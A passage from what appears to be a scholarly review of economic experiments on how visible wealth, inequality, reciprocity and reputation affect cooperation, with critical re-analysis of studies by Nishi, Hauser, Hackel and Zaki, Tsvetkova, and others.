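To explain these differences, Nishi and colleagues compared each player's current wealth with the average wealth of her neighbours. When wealth was visible and starting inequality was high, players richer than their neighbours were less likely to cooperate than those who were poorer (log-odds coefficient −0.633, p < 0.001). When wealth was visible and everyone had started equal, richer players were more likely to cooperate (0.370, p = 0.027). For a player who would otherwise cooperate half the time, being richer than her neighbours lowers the probability of cooperating to about 35 per cent in the high-inequality groups and raises it to about 59 per cent in the equal ones. Being richer made no significant difference in groups with low inequality, or in any group where wealth was hidden.

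When a poorer player cooperates and her richer neighbour does not, she loses 50 units and the neighbour gains 100, so the gap between them widens by 150. If only the richer player cooperates, the gap narrows by 150. Behaviour in the unequal groups therefore preserved inequality, while behaviour in the equal groups limited it. This was mainly because players repeated their earlier choices. Richer players who had refused to cooperate tended to keep refusing in the unequal groups, and those who had cooperated tended to keep cooperating in the equal groups.

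*Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022) gives reasons to expect either pattern. Wealthy people may cooperate less because they depend less on others, or more because they feel obliged to be generous to those who have less. Behaviour in the equal groups differs from that in the Cologne trust game, where players who became rich after an equal start sent a smaller share of their wealth. But in Cologne the amount at risk grew with the trustor's wealth, while in the network game cooperation cost the same for rich and poor players with the same number of neighbours.

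The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of visibility, because the experimenters randomly assigned players' starting wealth but not their wealth in later rounds. In round 1, when chance alone determined who was richer than her neighbours, being richer did not predict cooperation in any condition. In later rounds, wealth also depended on past behaviour, since a player who refuses to cooperate saves money. The regressions adjust for what each player did in the previous round but not for her whole history. However, the same problem should have affected the groups with hidden wealth, and richer players there did not behave differently from poorer ones. Seeing wealth therefore probably changed how richer players behaved, but the coefficients may misstate the size of the change.

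Nishi and colleagues also simulated groups whose members followed simple rules estimated from the experiment. The simulations roughly reproduced the observed changes in inequality, which shows that the individual behaviour is enough to produce the group results. The simulations are not independent evidence for that behaviour, because the rules came from the same data.

### Whether inequality alone did harm

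Nishi and colleagues conclude that inequality alone had "relatively little effect" on cooperation, the number of ties and overall wealth, and that the visibility of wealth was the real problem. Their estimates support this only in part. The reported coefficients describe a change in the starting Gini from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). No group came close to a Gini of 1, so the next table rescales the coefficients to a change from 0 to 0.4, the largest difference in the experiment.

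| Outcome | Reported coefficient (Gini from 0 to 1) | Change for a Gini from 0 to 0.4 | 95 per cent range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | −8.4 points | −3.3 points | −11.9 to +5.2 points |
| Number of neighbours | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.7 to +0.3 |
| Average wealth | −670 units | −268 units | −491 to −44 units |

The estimated effect of inequality on cooperation is small and could easily be due to chance. But the range of plausible effects includes a fall of almost 12 percentage points, more than half the effect of visibility, so the data rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

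The 268-unit reduction in wealth is statistically significant (p = 0.019). It is about 12 per cent of the average wealth in equal groups with hidden wealth, and a little over half of the reduction caused by visibility. Wealth can fall this much without a detectable effect on cooperation because small losses accumulate. Each time someone cooperates, the group gains 50 units for every neighbour she has. If cooperation falls by 3 points and everyone has 0.7 fewer neighbours, average wealth over ten rounds falls by roughly 200 units, which is most of the estimated loss.

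In the supplement, Nishi and colleagues call the effect on wealth "somewhat transient" because it was no longer significant in the last five rounds (p = 0.066). The estimate for those rounds was less certain, but it was larger than the estimate for the whole game (−926 compared with −670 for a Gini change from 0 to 1), so the figures give no sign that the effect faded.

The design also limits what "inequality alone" can mean in the groups with hidden wealth. Players in those groups saw only their own wealth, so they could not resent inequality or feel obliged by it. Starting inequality could affect their behaviour only through the size of their own endowment. The groups with visible wealth provide a better test of how people respond to inequality. In those groups, raising the starting Gini from 0 to 0.4 lowered cooperation by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, but the standard errors imply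 a range of roughly 15 points lower to 10 points higher.

This game may also have limited the harm inequality could do, compared with an ordinary public goods game. In the pooled public goods experiments, the main problem was that rich members gave a smaller share of their endowments. Here, every player who cooperated, rich or poor, gave each neighbour a fixed 100 units.

### Comparison and competition

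In *Visible inequality breeds more inequality*, a commentary published with the paper, the economist Simon Gächter (2015) emphasised that seeing other people's wealth changed behaviour even though it did not change anyone's incentives. He attributes this to social comparison. A player who wants to be ahead of her neighbours has a strong reason not to cooperate, because each gift costs her 50 units and gives the neighbour 100. Gächter cites a few earlier experiments in which publishing individual payoffs made people more competitive and, in public goods games, more likely to free-ride.

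Social comparison could explain why visibility reduced cooperation even in groups that started equal. Nishi and colleagues suggest more specific motives, including a tendency to see the game as a contest, a concern for status and a fear of coming last. They measured none of these, so the experiment provides little evidence for one over another. Visible wealth also made it easier to notice that people who refused to cooperate were getting richer, which could have discouraged cooperation even among players who did not care about their rank.

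Gächter finds it surprising that making wealth visible hardly affected inequality in the groups that started equal. Wealth in those groups became unequal during the game, and players could see this, so they might have been expected to behave like players in the unequal groups. He suggests that ten rounds may have been too few. Nishi and colleagues extended their simulations to 20 rounds and found that the effects of visibility persisted, but their simulated players kept following the rules estimated from the first ten rounds, so the simulations cannot show whether real players would start to behave differently as inequality grew.

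Gächter also asks whether the results depend on the network and on players' freedom to change their ties. Other experiments suggest that the effect of visible wealth on inequality, at least, depends on the game. *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks* (2019) reports additional sessions with 1,200 people, in which showing players how much their neighbours had received made no difference to wealth inequality. In *Inequality and fairness with heterogeneous endowments* (2022), players with unequal endowments chose partners for mutual exchange, and their final scores were more equal when outcomes were visible. That game gave players little opportunity to exploit one another, whereas a player in Nishi and colleagues' networks could keep taking from generous neighbours until they ended their ties with her.

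### Judging gifts without knowing the giver's income

When people can see the size of a gift but not how much the giver has, someone who gives little may be stingy or poor. *Invisible Inequality Leads to Punishing the Poor and Rewarding the Rich* (Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments on how people behave in this situation, with American participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

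In the first experiment, 315 people chose which of five real donors should receive a $1 bonus. The donors' charitable gifts matched the American averages for their income groups, from $1,874 for a donor who earned less than $25,000 to $4,130 for one who earned between $100,000 and $200,000. The poorest donor had thus given at least 7.5 per cent of her income, and the richest between 2 and 4 per cent. When participants saw only the gifts, 57 per cent chose the richest donor and 29 per cent chose the poorest. When they also saw incomes, 3 per cent chose the richest and 85 per cent chose the poorest. They may have wanted to reward the greater sacrifice or thought that the poorest donor needed the dollar most, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

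### Rewards and punishments in unequal groups

The second experiment was a public goods game in which group members could reward or punish one another. Hauser and colleagues put 855 people into groups of five, and 600 of them were in groups that finished all ten rounds. The five members received 4, 9, 13, 19 and 55 units each round, in proportion to the incomes of each fifth of American households in 2007. This distribution is much more unequal than those in most public goods experiments. Contributions were doubled and divided equally, so m, each member's return per unit contributed, was 0.4.

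After seeing what each member had contributed, players could spend up to 2 units on each of the others. In some groups, each unit spent added 3 units to the other player's payoff, and in the rest it subtracted 3. Half of the groups could see everyone's income, while players in the other half knew only their own income and the group's total of 100 units. Labels changed every round, so nobody could take revenge on a particular person.

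The next table gives the average amounts that the poorest and richest members received, estimated with regressions that fit a straight line across the five income ranks.

| What members received each round | Poorest member | Richest member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, incomes hidden | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Reward, incomes visible | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Punishment, incomes hidden | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Punishment, incomes visible | 1.8 | 4.6 |

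People rewarded the rich more and punished the poor more when incomes were hidden, and did the opposite when incomes were visible. Three of these four results are highly significant. The exception is the tendency to punish the poor when incomes were hidden (p = 0.042), which narrowly misses significance when the researchers use the logarithm of income instead of income rank.

The reversal occurred because players could judge contributions as a share of income only when incomes were visible. Across all groups, the poorest members contributed 2.8 of their 4 units on average, or 71 per cent, while the richest contributed 20.5 of their 55, or 37 per cent. When incomes were hidden, players based rewards and punishments on the number of units contributed, so the rich looked generous. The poor looked generous when incomes were visible, because players then relied mainly on the share contributed.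 Many people seem to care about the sacrifice a gift requires, but they can respond only to the benefit it produces if they don't know the giver's income.

Members also contributed more when incomes were visible, giving an average of 10.3 units a round instead of 8.6 (p = 0.002). Most of the increase came from the richest members. When incomes were hidden, their contributions fell from about 22 units in the first round to 12 in the last, according to the fitted trend. When incomes were visible, they fell only from about 25 to 22, a change that could be due to chance. Final payoffs were more equal with visible incomes, with a Gini coefficient of 0.17 instead of 0.24. The richest member earned about 5 units less per round than with hidden incomes, and the poorest about 6 more.

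When incomes were visible, rich members received more punishment and less reward than poor members who contributed the same share of their income. Hauser and colleagues suggest that spite may have played a part. A dislike of inequality could have the same effect, since a player who spends 1 unit to take 3 from someone richer narrows the gap between them by 2. Players may also have had a practical reason, because persuading the richest member to contribute another tenth of her income adds 5.5 units to the pot, compared with 0.4 for the poorest.

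### When income reflects performance

In the third experiment, group members earned their place in the income distribution by counting zeros in grids of digits. The best performer in each group received 51 units a round and the worst received 3. Players could now either reward or punish each of the others. The researchers also told everyone that the incomes matched the American distribution, so players in groups with hidden incomes knew that a small contribution might come from someone poor.

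Again, richer members received more favourable treatment when incomes were hidden (p = 0.042) and less favourable treatment when they were visible (p < 0.001). Visible incomes raised average contributions from 7.9 to 11.1 units and lowered the Gini coefficient of final payoffs from 0.26 to 0.12. With visible incomes, the rich no longer gave a significantly smaller share than the poor. People evidently did not see earned incomes as a reason to expect less from the rich. The experiment does not rule out an effect of merit, because it had no groups with random incomes and differed from the second experiment in several other ways.

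Almost a third of the groups in this experiment broke up early because somebody left. Groups that contributed less and gave fewer rewards were more likely to break up, but only when incomes were visible. Transparency may therefore look more successful in later rounds than it was, because some of the groups where it worked badly had already broken up. Hauser and colleagues included the unfinished groups in their main analysis and found similar results without them. This helps, but the groups that broke up early still provided fewer decisions to analyze. The second experiment had a similar dropout rate, but dropout was not linked to contributions or rewards, so its results are more reliable.

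### Who should pay a school tax

The fourth experiment used a hypothetical question about taxes. Participants saw how much parents at five schools had given on average to parent-teacher associations, which raise money for equipment and staff. They then chose which school's parents should pay a new tax to benefit all five. Half of the 313 participants also saw the average household income at each school. The figures came from the five boroughs of New York.

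| Household income | Average donation | Chosen to pay, incomes hidden | Chosen to pay, incomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,176 | $353 | 42% | 7% |
| $51,141 | $1,227 | 3% | 2% |
| $60,422 | $4,249 | 9% | 5% |
| $71,622 | $9,759 | 42% | 9% |
| $75,575 | $1,486 | 4% | 77% |

Hauser and colleagues conclude that people taxed mostly poorer districts when incomes were hidden. The percentages, calculated from their regressions, don't quite support this. Participants were equally likely to tax the poorest parents, who had given the least, and the second-richest parents, who had given the most. Some participants may have wanted to make up for a low contribution, while others, unable to see incomes, may have taken a $9,759 donation as a sign that the parents could afford to pay more.

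The shift towards the richest parents when incomes were visible is very large, but its cause is unclear because these parents had also given relatively little. Participants may have been punishing them for their low contributions, as the researchers suggest, or taxing those most able to pay.

### When visible wealth helps

Both teams used the same online labour market and found large effects, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain why visibility reduced cooperation in one setting and increased it in the other. The settings differed much more in what people could learn from seeing wealth and what they could do about it.

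In the networks, players already knew whether each neighbour had cooperated, and everyone who cooperated gave the same amount per neighbour. Knowing a neighbour's wealth showed players who was ahead but helped little in judging her behaviour. In Hauser and colleagues' groups, contributions ranged from nothing to 55 units, and 4 units could be a small fraction of one member's income or everything another member had. Players in these groups needed to know incomes to judge contributions fairly.

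The kind of wealth shown may also matter. Players in the networks saw a running total that changed with each round's results, like a score. Hauser and colleagues showed players a fixed income, which indicated how much each person could afford to give but not how well she was doing in the game.

Hauser and colleagues point to the lack of rewards and punishments in the networks. A player there who resented a rich neighbour's refusal to cooperate could only stop helping all her neighbours, including those who had helped her, or wait for a chance to cut the tie. In the public goods games, players could punish individuals, and the richest members kept contributing when incomes were visible. The reward and punishment stage probably explains much of this, since the richest members' contributions differed far less at the start than at the end. But every group in those two games could reward or punish,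 so the experiments do not show what effect visible incomes would have had without this option.

Social comparison and fairer judgement can operate at the same time. Even in the groups where transparency raised contributions, people punished rich players more than those players' contributions alone would explain. An experiment that varied both the visibility of wealth and the ability to reward or punish could measure how much comparison and judgement each affect cooperation. If Hauser and colleagues are right, visible wealth should reduce cooperation when players can only compare themselves with others, and increase it when they can also reward people who give a large share of what they have.

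## Reciprocity and ratings that favour wealthier givers

When Hauser and colleagues let group members see one another's incomes, people rewarded poor members for giving a large share of their income. The psychologists Leor Hackel and Jamil Zaki also showed participants how much each giver had available to give, but participants still treated wealthier givers better than equally generous poorer ones.

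### Returning points to wealthy and less wealthy givers

*Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation* (Hackel and Zaki, 2018) reports two experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality*. In the first, the researchers randomly gave some online participants a total of 200 points and others 60, to be converted into cash later. These givers repeatedly chose whether to share 20 or 50 per cent of what they had with a future participant.

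The next table shows what each kind of giver would part with over the whole experiment by always making the same choice.

| Giver's total points | Always shares 20% | Always shares 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 100 |
| 60 | 12 | 30 |

A wealthy giver who always picks the stingy option thus hands over more points than a poorer giver who always picks the generous one. Anyone who judges generosity by points given will wrongly rate the wealthy giver as more generous.

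A separate group of participants, the recipients, then repeatedly chose which giver to interact with. In each round, they saw how many points the giver had and how many the giver shared, so they could work out the proportion shared. Afterwards, in a task they had not expected, they could return points to each giver. They had the same number of points to divide with every giver and nothing to gain from favouring anyone.

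Recipients returned more to givers who typically shared half than to those who shared less. They also returned more to wealthier givers than to poorer ones who had been equally generous. The wealthier givers had started with more points, and these larger returns put them further ahead.

Inequality aversion predicts that recipients will instead favour poorer givers, to narrow the gap. After sharing half of their points, a wealthy giver still has 100 and a poorer one has 30. In the dice experiments at Chapman University, trustees did return a smaller share to richer trustors.

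Hackel interprets this as people "see[ing] kindness through wealth-tinted glasses". But recipients may have seen the givers' kindness accurately and still felt they owed more to the person who had given them more. Even returning a fixed fraction of what one receives favours the rich. Trustees in Valencia roughly followed this rule, so richer trustors got more points back even though they had sent a smaller share of their endowments.

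### Star ratings and investors

In the second experiment, recipients rated givers from one to five stars instead of returning points. The researchers told recipients that the ratings would help future investors decide whom to trust. Wealthier givers again received higher ratings than equally generous poorer ones. Among givers who never chose to share half, the wealthier ones were rated 0.8 stars higher on average. Investors then chose the highest-rated giver 93 per cent of the time.

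A feeling of debt explains this result less easily, because a rating doesn't directly repay the giver. Some recipients may still have given stars as thanks, while others may have been predicting that a giver who had handed them many points would do the same for an investor.

Such a forecast makes sense if the giver's wealth carries over to the new setting. Suppose instead that every giver will have 60 points to divide with an investor and will share the same fraction as before. A giver who shares half will hand over 30 points and one who shares a fifth will hand over 12, however many points either had earlier. The investor then needs to know only the fraction, and a rating that partly reflects past wealth will mislead her. If the wealthy giver will again have more to divide, the same rating is useful.

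A modest bias among raters can produce a very large difference in givers' income, depending on how investors use the ratings. If two equally generous givers have ratings of 3.8 and 3.0, an investor who divides her money in proportion to the ratings puts 56 per cent with the first and 44 per cent with the second. An investor who always picks the top-rated giver puts everything with the first, and would do so even if the ratings were 3.1 and 3.0.

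*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports on games that people in four communities played with neighbours they knew. People with a reputation for generosity were more likely to receive money, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, and less likely to have others take money from them. But their reputation did not protect them in a game where players could pay to punish one another. In the coastal community, people with generous reputations were more likely to be punished (a correlation of 0.23).

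### How learning from points produces the bias

Hackel and Zaki found that a model of reinforcement learning described their results well. In such models, people learn the value of a choice by trying it and seeing what it brings. The standard form has a person keep a running estimate for each partner and correct it after every interaction:

new estimate = old estimate + r × (latest result − old estimate)

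The learning rate, r, lies between 0 and 1. If the latest result is better than expected, the estimate rises, and it rises faster when r is large.

The "result" can be either the number of points received or the share given. Suppose a wealthy giver has 20 points in every round, a poorer one has 6, and both always give half. The recipient interacts with each repeatedly, starts with estimates of zero and has a learning rate of 0.3.

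| Interactions with each giver | Points expected from the wealthy giver | Points expected from the poorer giver | Share expected from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Many | 10 | 3 | 50% |

Someone who learns what share of their points each giver gives ends up with the same opinion of both, but if she learns how many points each gives, she values the wealthy giver more than three times as highly. She becomes more certain of this judgment with further experience.

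Most people probably learn about both. To see what a mixture does, let W be the weight a recipient puts on points and 1 − W the weight she puts on shares. For simplicity, the next table uses the totals from the first one and scales both measures so that the largest gift (100 points) and the largest share (50 per cent) each count as 1:

value of a giver = W × (points given ÷ 100) + (1 − W) × (share given ÷ 50%)

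| Giver | Points and share given | W = 0 | W = 0.25 | W = 0.5 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, generous | 100 (50%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poorer, generous | 30 (50%) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Wealthy, stingy | 40 (20%) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Poorer, stingy | 12 (20%) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Any weight on points makes a recipient favour the wealthier of two equally generous givers. The recipient prefers a stingy wealthy giver to a generous poorer one only if that weight, W, is above six sevenths (about 86 per cent). The exact threshold depends on how one scales points and shares, but this second mistake always requires much more weight on points than the first. Hackel and Zaki's main finding concerns equally generous givers, so it is consistent with recipients who cared mostly about generosity.

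The best evidence for the model comes from differences between individuals. Hackel and Zaki report that the people who gave more weight to money than to generosity while learning also helped wealthier givers most strongly. The model predicts this, but it is only a correlation. People who think mainly about money might both learn from points and believe that larger gifts deserve larger repayments, without the first causing the second.

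Learning from points made sense while recipients were choosing givers, because they earned more by returning to whoever gave them the most. It became a bias only when they used the same estimates in a later stage, where they had nothing more to earn.

The effort of calculating shares may also explain why Hackel and Zaki's recipients favoured wealthier givers, while visible incomes led people to favour the poor in Hauser and colleagues' public goods games. Hackel and Zaki's recipients had to divide one number by another in each round and remember the answer for each giver, while the points they received came as a single number that mattered to them directly. Players in the public goods games judged a contribution immediately after seeing it, next to an income that stayed the same in every round. Showing recipients the percentage given would test this explanation. The bias should shrink if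 it comes from the effort of calculating shares, and remain if people simply feel they owe more for larger gifts.

### People do notice generosity

Bradshaw and McGettigan (2021), in *Instrumental learning in social interactions*, used a similar task to separate the number of points a partner gave from the proportion they shared. Their 192 participants repeatedly chose between pairs of partners, then saw how many points the chosen partner had shared and how many had been available. For example, one partner shared an average of 20 points out of 100 and another shared 10 out of 25, so the first gave twice as many points but the second gave twice the proportion. Half of the participants believed they were choosing between people who had made these decisions earlier, and the other half believed they were choosing between slot machines.

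When pictures represented the partners, participants learned about both points and generosity, but prioritised generosity if they thought the partners were human. Earlier experiments by Hackel and others found the same. People therefore don't treat a human partner simply as a source of income, even when told to earn as much as possible.

The result changed when participants heard voices instead of seeing pictures. They chose partners according to points alone, although they said afterwards that they liked the more generous ones better. Voices are harder to tell apart than faces, so participants may have had more trouble keeping track of two facts about each partner.

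Raihani and Barclay compared wealth and fairness more directly in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (2016). In a modified dictator game, people chose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared it. When two partners were equally fair, or equally unfair, people usually preferred the richer one. But they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, and this preference was particularly strong when partners' wealth could change.

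The middle columns of the table above show this pattern, in which wealth makes a difference between equally generous partners but does not outweigh a large difference in generosity. It also makes sense as a strategy, because a partner's wealth is a less useful guide to future gifts if she may soon lose it, whereas a habit of sharing fairly is likely to last. Choosing a richer partner can thus be a sound decision about the future, unlike returning points to wealthy givers in Hackel and Zaki's surprise task.

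### When wealthy partners have more to offer

In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, Melamed, Simpson and colleagues studied what happens when a wealthy partner's cooperation really is worth more. They put 1,080 people into 40 online networks of about 27 players, each of whom started with about four partners. In each of 19 rounds, a player gave between 0 and 50 units to her partners. Everyone started with 1,000 units in some networks, while in others endowments were unequal (Gini coefficient 0.3) but averaged 1,000. Players could see their partners' endowments.

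In half of the conditions, the experimenters doubled every gift, whoever gave it. In the other half, a gift's value to its recipient rose with the giver's endowment, as when a wealthy business partner can offer more than a poor one for the same effort. Every three rounds, players could drop one partner and propose a tie to someone new, which formed only if that person agreed.

Melamed and colleagues report that players gave less to wealthier partners when all gifts were doubled, but more when wealthy partners' gifts were worth more. The next table shows the sum of their regression coefficients for each of the four conditions. A positive number means that players gave more to wealthier partners.

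| | Equal endowments at the start | Unequal endowments at the start |
|---|---|---|
| All gifts doubled | −1.43 | −0.33 |
| Wealthy partners' gifts worth more | −0.32 | +0.78 |

Making wealthy partners' gifts more valuable raised the measure of how much players favoured wealthier partners by 1.11, whether networks started equal or unequal (p = 0.02). But players gave more to wealthier partners only in networks that also started unequal. In networks that started equal, the change removed most of a tendency to give wealthier partners less.

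Each player made one decision per round, which applied to all her partners, so she could not send 50 units to a rich partner and 10 to a poor one. The regression showing that players gave more to wealthier partners therefore compares rounds when a player's partners were wealthier on average with rounds when they were poorer. The researchers expect that the effect would have been larger if players had decided separately for each partner.

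Players showed the clearest preference for wealth when they chose new partners. They favoured wealthier candidates even when all gifts were doubled (coefficient 0.29, p < 0.001), and about twice as strongly when wealthy partners' gifts were worth more (0.58). The stronger preference is easy to explain as strategy, but the weaker one is closer to Hackel and Zaki's result, because wealthy partners' gifts were worth no more than anyone else's when all gifts were doubled. However, players did not favour wealth consistently, since they were also more likely to drop wealthier partners than poorer ones who cooperated equally.

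Players choosing a new partner saw each candidate's endowment and how much the candidate's current partners had received from her in the previous round. Where wealth made gifts more valuable, a wealthy candidate's partners received more than a poor candidate's, even if both candidates gave up the same number of units. The amount received therefore reflected both generosity and wealth, as the star ratings did, but here it was an accurate guide to what a new partner could expect.

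These choices left 15.5 per cent of participants with no partners by the end. Losing every partner was most likely in networks that started unequal and made wealthy partners' gifts more valuable, even after adjusting for wealth and for how much each person had given. Wealthier players lost fewer partners when their gifts were worth more, while poorer players lost about the same number in both conditions.

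The effect on the distribution of money was smaller. Making wealthy partners' gifts more valuable raised the Gini coefficient at the end of the game by 0.016, a weakly significant effect (p = 0.08), while starting with unequal endowments raised it by 0.044. These estimates exclude the extra money that the more valuable gifts created directly. The game also limited how much the Gini coefficient could vary. It fell between 0.07 and 0.27 in 95 per cent of the researchers' simulations, and an increase of 0.016 is about a twelfth of that range. Inequality did rise faster over the 19 rounds when wealthy partners' gifts were worth more, but a longer game would be needed to show how far this trend continues.

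### Public records among players who start equal

If reputations favour people who are already ahead, making past behaviour public might increase inequality. Tsvetkova (2021) tested this in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* by re-analysing data from nine experiments in which groups of ten or more played a repeated game. Each experiment compared players who had more information about others' past actions with players who had less or none. The original articles had not reported on inequality, so their authors could not have selected results for publication on that basis.

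Tsvetkova distinguishes two kinds of inequality. The first is the spread of final earnings, which she measures with the Gini coefficient. The second is a mismatch between earnings and cooperation, which she measures with the correlation between how often people cooperated and how much they earned. A correlation of 1 means that people who cooperated more always earned more, and −1 means that they always earned less.

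The payoffs in her computer model show why the two can diverge. Two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. The table applies these payoffs to a large, simplified group in which some people always cooperate and the rest never do.

| Group | Average payoff of cooperators | Average payoff of others | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
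| Half cooperate, partners drawn at random | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Nine in ten cooperate, partners drawn at random | 4.5 | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| Half cooperate, and they meet only one another | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.21 |

More people cooperate in the second row than in the first, and earnings are less spread out, but those who refuse to cooperate still earn the most. In the third row, earnings are more spread out than in the first, but cooperators now earn the most. Whether inequality is worse in the third row depends on whether one objects to differences in earnings as such or to differences that reward people who refuse to cooperate.

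Tsvetkova's simulations included persistent cooperators, persistent defectors and players who cooperated if enough of their partners had. Public records reduced the spread of earnings when the program drew new partners at random in every round. When players could choose partners, records sometimes increased the spread, mainly in groups with many persistent defectors, because cooperators used the records to exclude them. With either kind of matching, records almost always made earnings correspond more closely to cooperation.

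The experiments with random matching support the first prediction. Records lowered the spread in seven of eight comparisons, significantly so in three. If records had no effect, at least seven of eight independent comparisons would show a reduction 3.5 per cent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because some comparisons share a control group and the test gives tiny and large differences equal weight.

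When players chose their partners, records had no consistent effect on the spread of earnings, raising it in ten of 23 comparisons. In eight comparisons, almost everyone cooperated with or without records, so earnings could hardly differ. Without these eight, the effect still had no clear direction.

Only one experiment with partner choice showed a significant increase in the spread, and it was unusual in two ways. Without records, players did not know what their own partners had done in the previous round. A cooperator also lost nothing by keeping a partner who refused to cooperate, since she earned zero from that partner whatever she did. Until the experimenters introduced records, players therefore lacked the information to exclude anyone and had little reason to do so.

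The evidence that records make earnings correspond better to cooperation is weaker than the simulations suggest. With random matching, the correspondence improved in six of eight comparisons, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.145). With partner choice, it improved in 12 of the 15 comparisons left after Tsvetkova excluded eight in which almost everyone cooperated (p = 0.018). Excluding them is reasonable, because a correlation means little when behaviour barely varies, but the result depends on that decision.

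An earlier pooled study, *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, found no systematic effect of reputation on inequality and suggested that reputation might matter only in certain kinds of network. Tsvetkova's separate analysis of random matching and partner choice follows up that suggestion.

These findings do not refute Hackel and Zaki's. The players in the nine experiments had the same choices and resources, so anyone who gave more points also made a larger sacrifice, and wealth could not be mistaken for generosity. Tsvetkova also kept only experiments with accurate records of what people had done, excluding those with gossip or subjective ratings, whereas Hackel and Zaki found bias in the stars that people awarded. Her results show that reputation need not create inequality among equals, but not how it affects people who start out unequal. She notes that correspondence means less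 when an arbitrary advantage is what allows someone to cooperate.

### Early luck in markets for trust

Reputation can create inequality even among equals when one person can serve everyone. Frey and van de Rijt (2016), in *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems*, had 336 people play trust games in groups of four trustors and four trustees, like buyers and sellers in an online market. In each round, one trustor either chose a trustee or kept her money. If the trustee honoured her trust, both earned 50 points. If he abused it, she earned nothing and he earned 80 or 100. Everyone else earned 30 points. The game had a one-in-six chance of ending after each round, so it lasted six rounds on average.

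In some games, trustors saw only the results of their own turns. In others, the first and third trustors shared their results with each other, as did the second and fourth. In a third set, everyone saw all the results.

Trustors tended to return to trustees who had honoured trust. If a trustee had done so in the most recent turn a trustor could see, she chose that trustee 59 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if she had picked one of the four at random. The longer a trustee's run of successes, the more likely trustors were to choose him again, and after five or more in a row they always did.

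Frey and van de Rijt call this a reputation cascade. The trustee who happens to be chosen first gets the chance to show that he is honest, which attracts the next trustor, while the other three never do. In a six-round game, a trustee who was chosen and honoured trust in every round would earn 300 points, while the three who were never chosen would earn 180 each.

The cascades came from a wish to avoid being cheated, rather than from habit or a shared liking for the same trustee. The researchers also ran games in which trustees gained nothing by abusing trust, so trustors had no reason to fear an untried one. In these games, trustors chose the previous trustee only 17 per cent of the time, slightly less than chance would produce.

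The games with two pairs of trustors show how arbitrary the winners were. In many cases, one pair's favourite trustee was someone the other pair never chose. If some trustees had succeeded because they were more honest, both pairs should have settled on the same ones. Trustors who shared information agreed with each other significantly more than those who did not (p = 0.007).

These results are compatible with Tsvetkova's. In most of the networks she analysed, players had similar numbers of partners, so nobody could attract the whole group. Partners also faced the same decision as each other, unlike buyers and sellers. She acknowledges both limits and accepts that reputation systems may produce lasting inequality in markets like the one Frey and van de Rijt built.

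The trustees in that market all started with the same resources, so luck decided which ones trustors tried first. Hackel and Zaki's ratings suggest that if the trustees had differed in wealth, trustors might often have tried the wealthier ones first, and cascades would then have preserved their lead. None of the experiments discussed here combined unequal endowments with such a market.

Frey and van de Rijt point to rules that limit the use of track records, such as the European Union's ban on considering them when public bodies compare bids. Such rules give newcomers a better chance but may reduce trust, since trustors in the experiment trusted more often, and had their trust honoured more often, when they shared more information. Tsvetkova suggests keeping the records and instead changing how people find partners, for example through search algorithms in online markets, so that someone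 with a poor reputation can still improve it.

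## A reputation model with unequal groups

The experiments on reputation varied how much givers had, but not which social group they belonged to. Outside the laboratory, wealth often varies with group membership, and people may judge members of another group more harshly than their own. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023) includes both features in a mathematical model. It extends the model in *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2014), where everyone was equally likely to lack the means to help.

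### How the model works

A very large population plays the donation game, with donors and recipients paired at random. In the main results, the benefit of help, b, is twice its cost, c. Everyone sees every encounter and privately labels the donor good or bad. The same two people almost never meet again, so a donor can gain from helping only through her reputation.

Everyone belongs to one of two visible groups, A or B. A group's economic stress is the probability that a donor from that group who intends to help lacks the means. When this happens, observers see only that the donor didn't help, so they record a refusal.

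Tolerant people ignore group membership. Intolerant people never help the other group and always judge its donors bad. They also judge members of their own group bad for helping outsiders and good for refusing them. In all other encounters, tolerant and intolerant people follow the same norm.

### The leading eight

For each combination of the donor's and the recipient's reputations, a norm in this model specifies whether the donor should help and how observers should judge help and refusal. That makes 12 yes-or-no choices, so there are 4,096 possible norms. In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms, known as the leading eight, that sustain a high level of cooperation and resist people who try to exploit them.

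Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that all eight share. Good people help one another and stay good. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse to help a bad one without losing her good reputation, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good one.

Theorists sort the eight norms into three families according to how well they resist people who never help. The families differ in their rules for cases where the donor and recipient both have bad reputations.

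| Family | Norms | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient | Her reputation if she helps | Her reputation if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Standing, Consistent Standing | Helps | Good | Bad |
| II | Simple Standing, Stern Judging and two others | Refuses | Good or bad, depending on the norm | Good |
| III | Staying, Judging | Refuses | Bad | Bad |

These rules matter most in a poor group, where many people have bad reputations because they lacked the means to help. When two such people meet under family II, the donor recovers her reputation by refusing, which costs nothing. Under family I she must help to recover it, so she stays bad if she lacks the means. Under family III neither helping nor refusing restores it.

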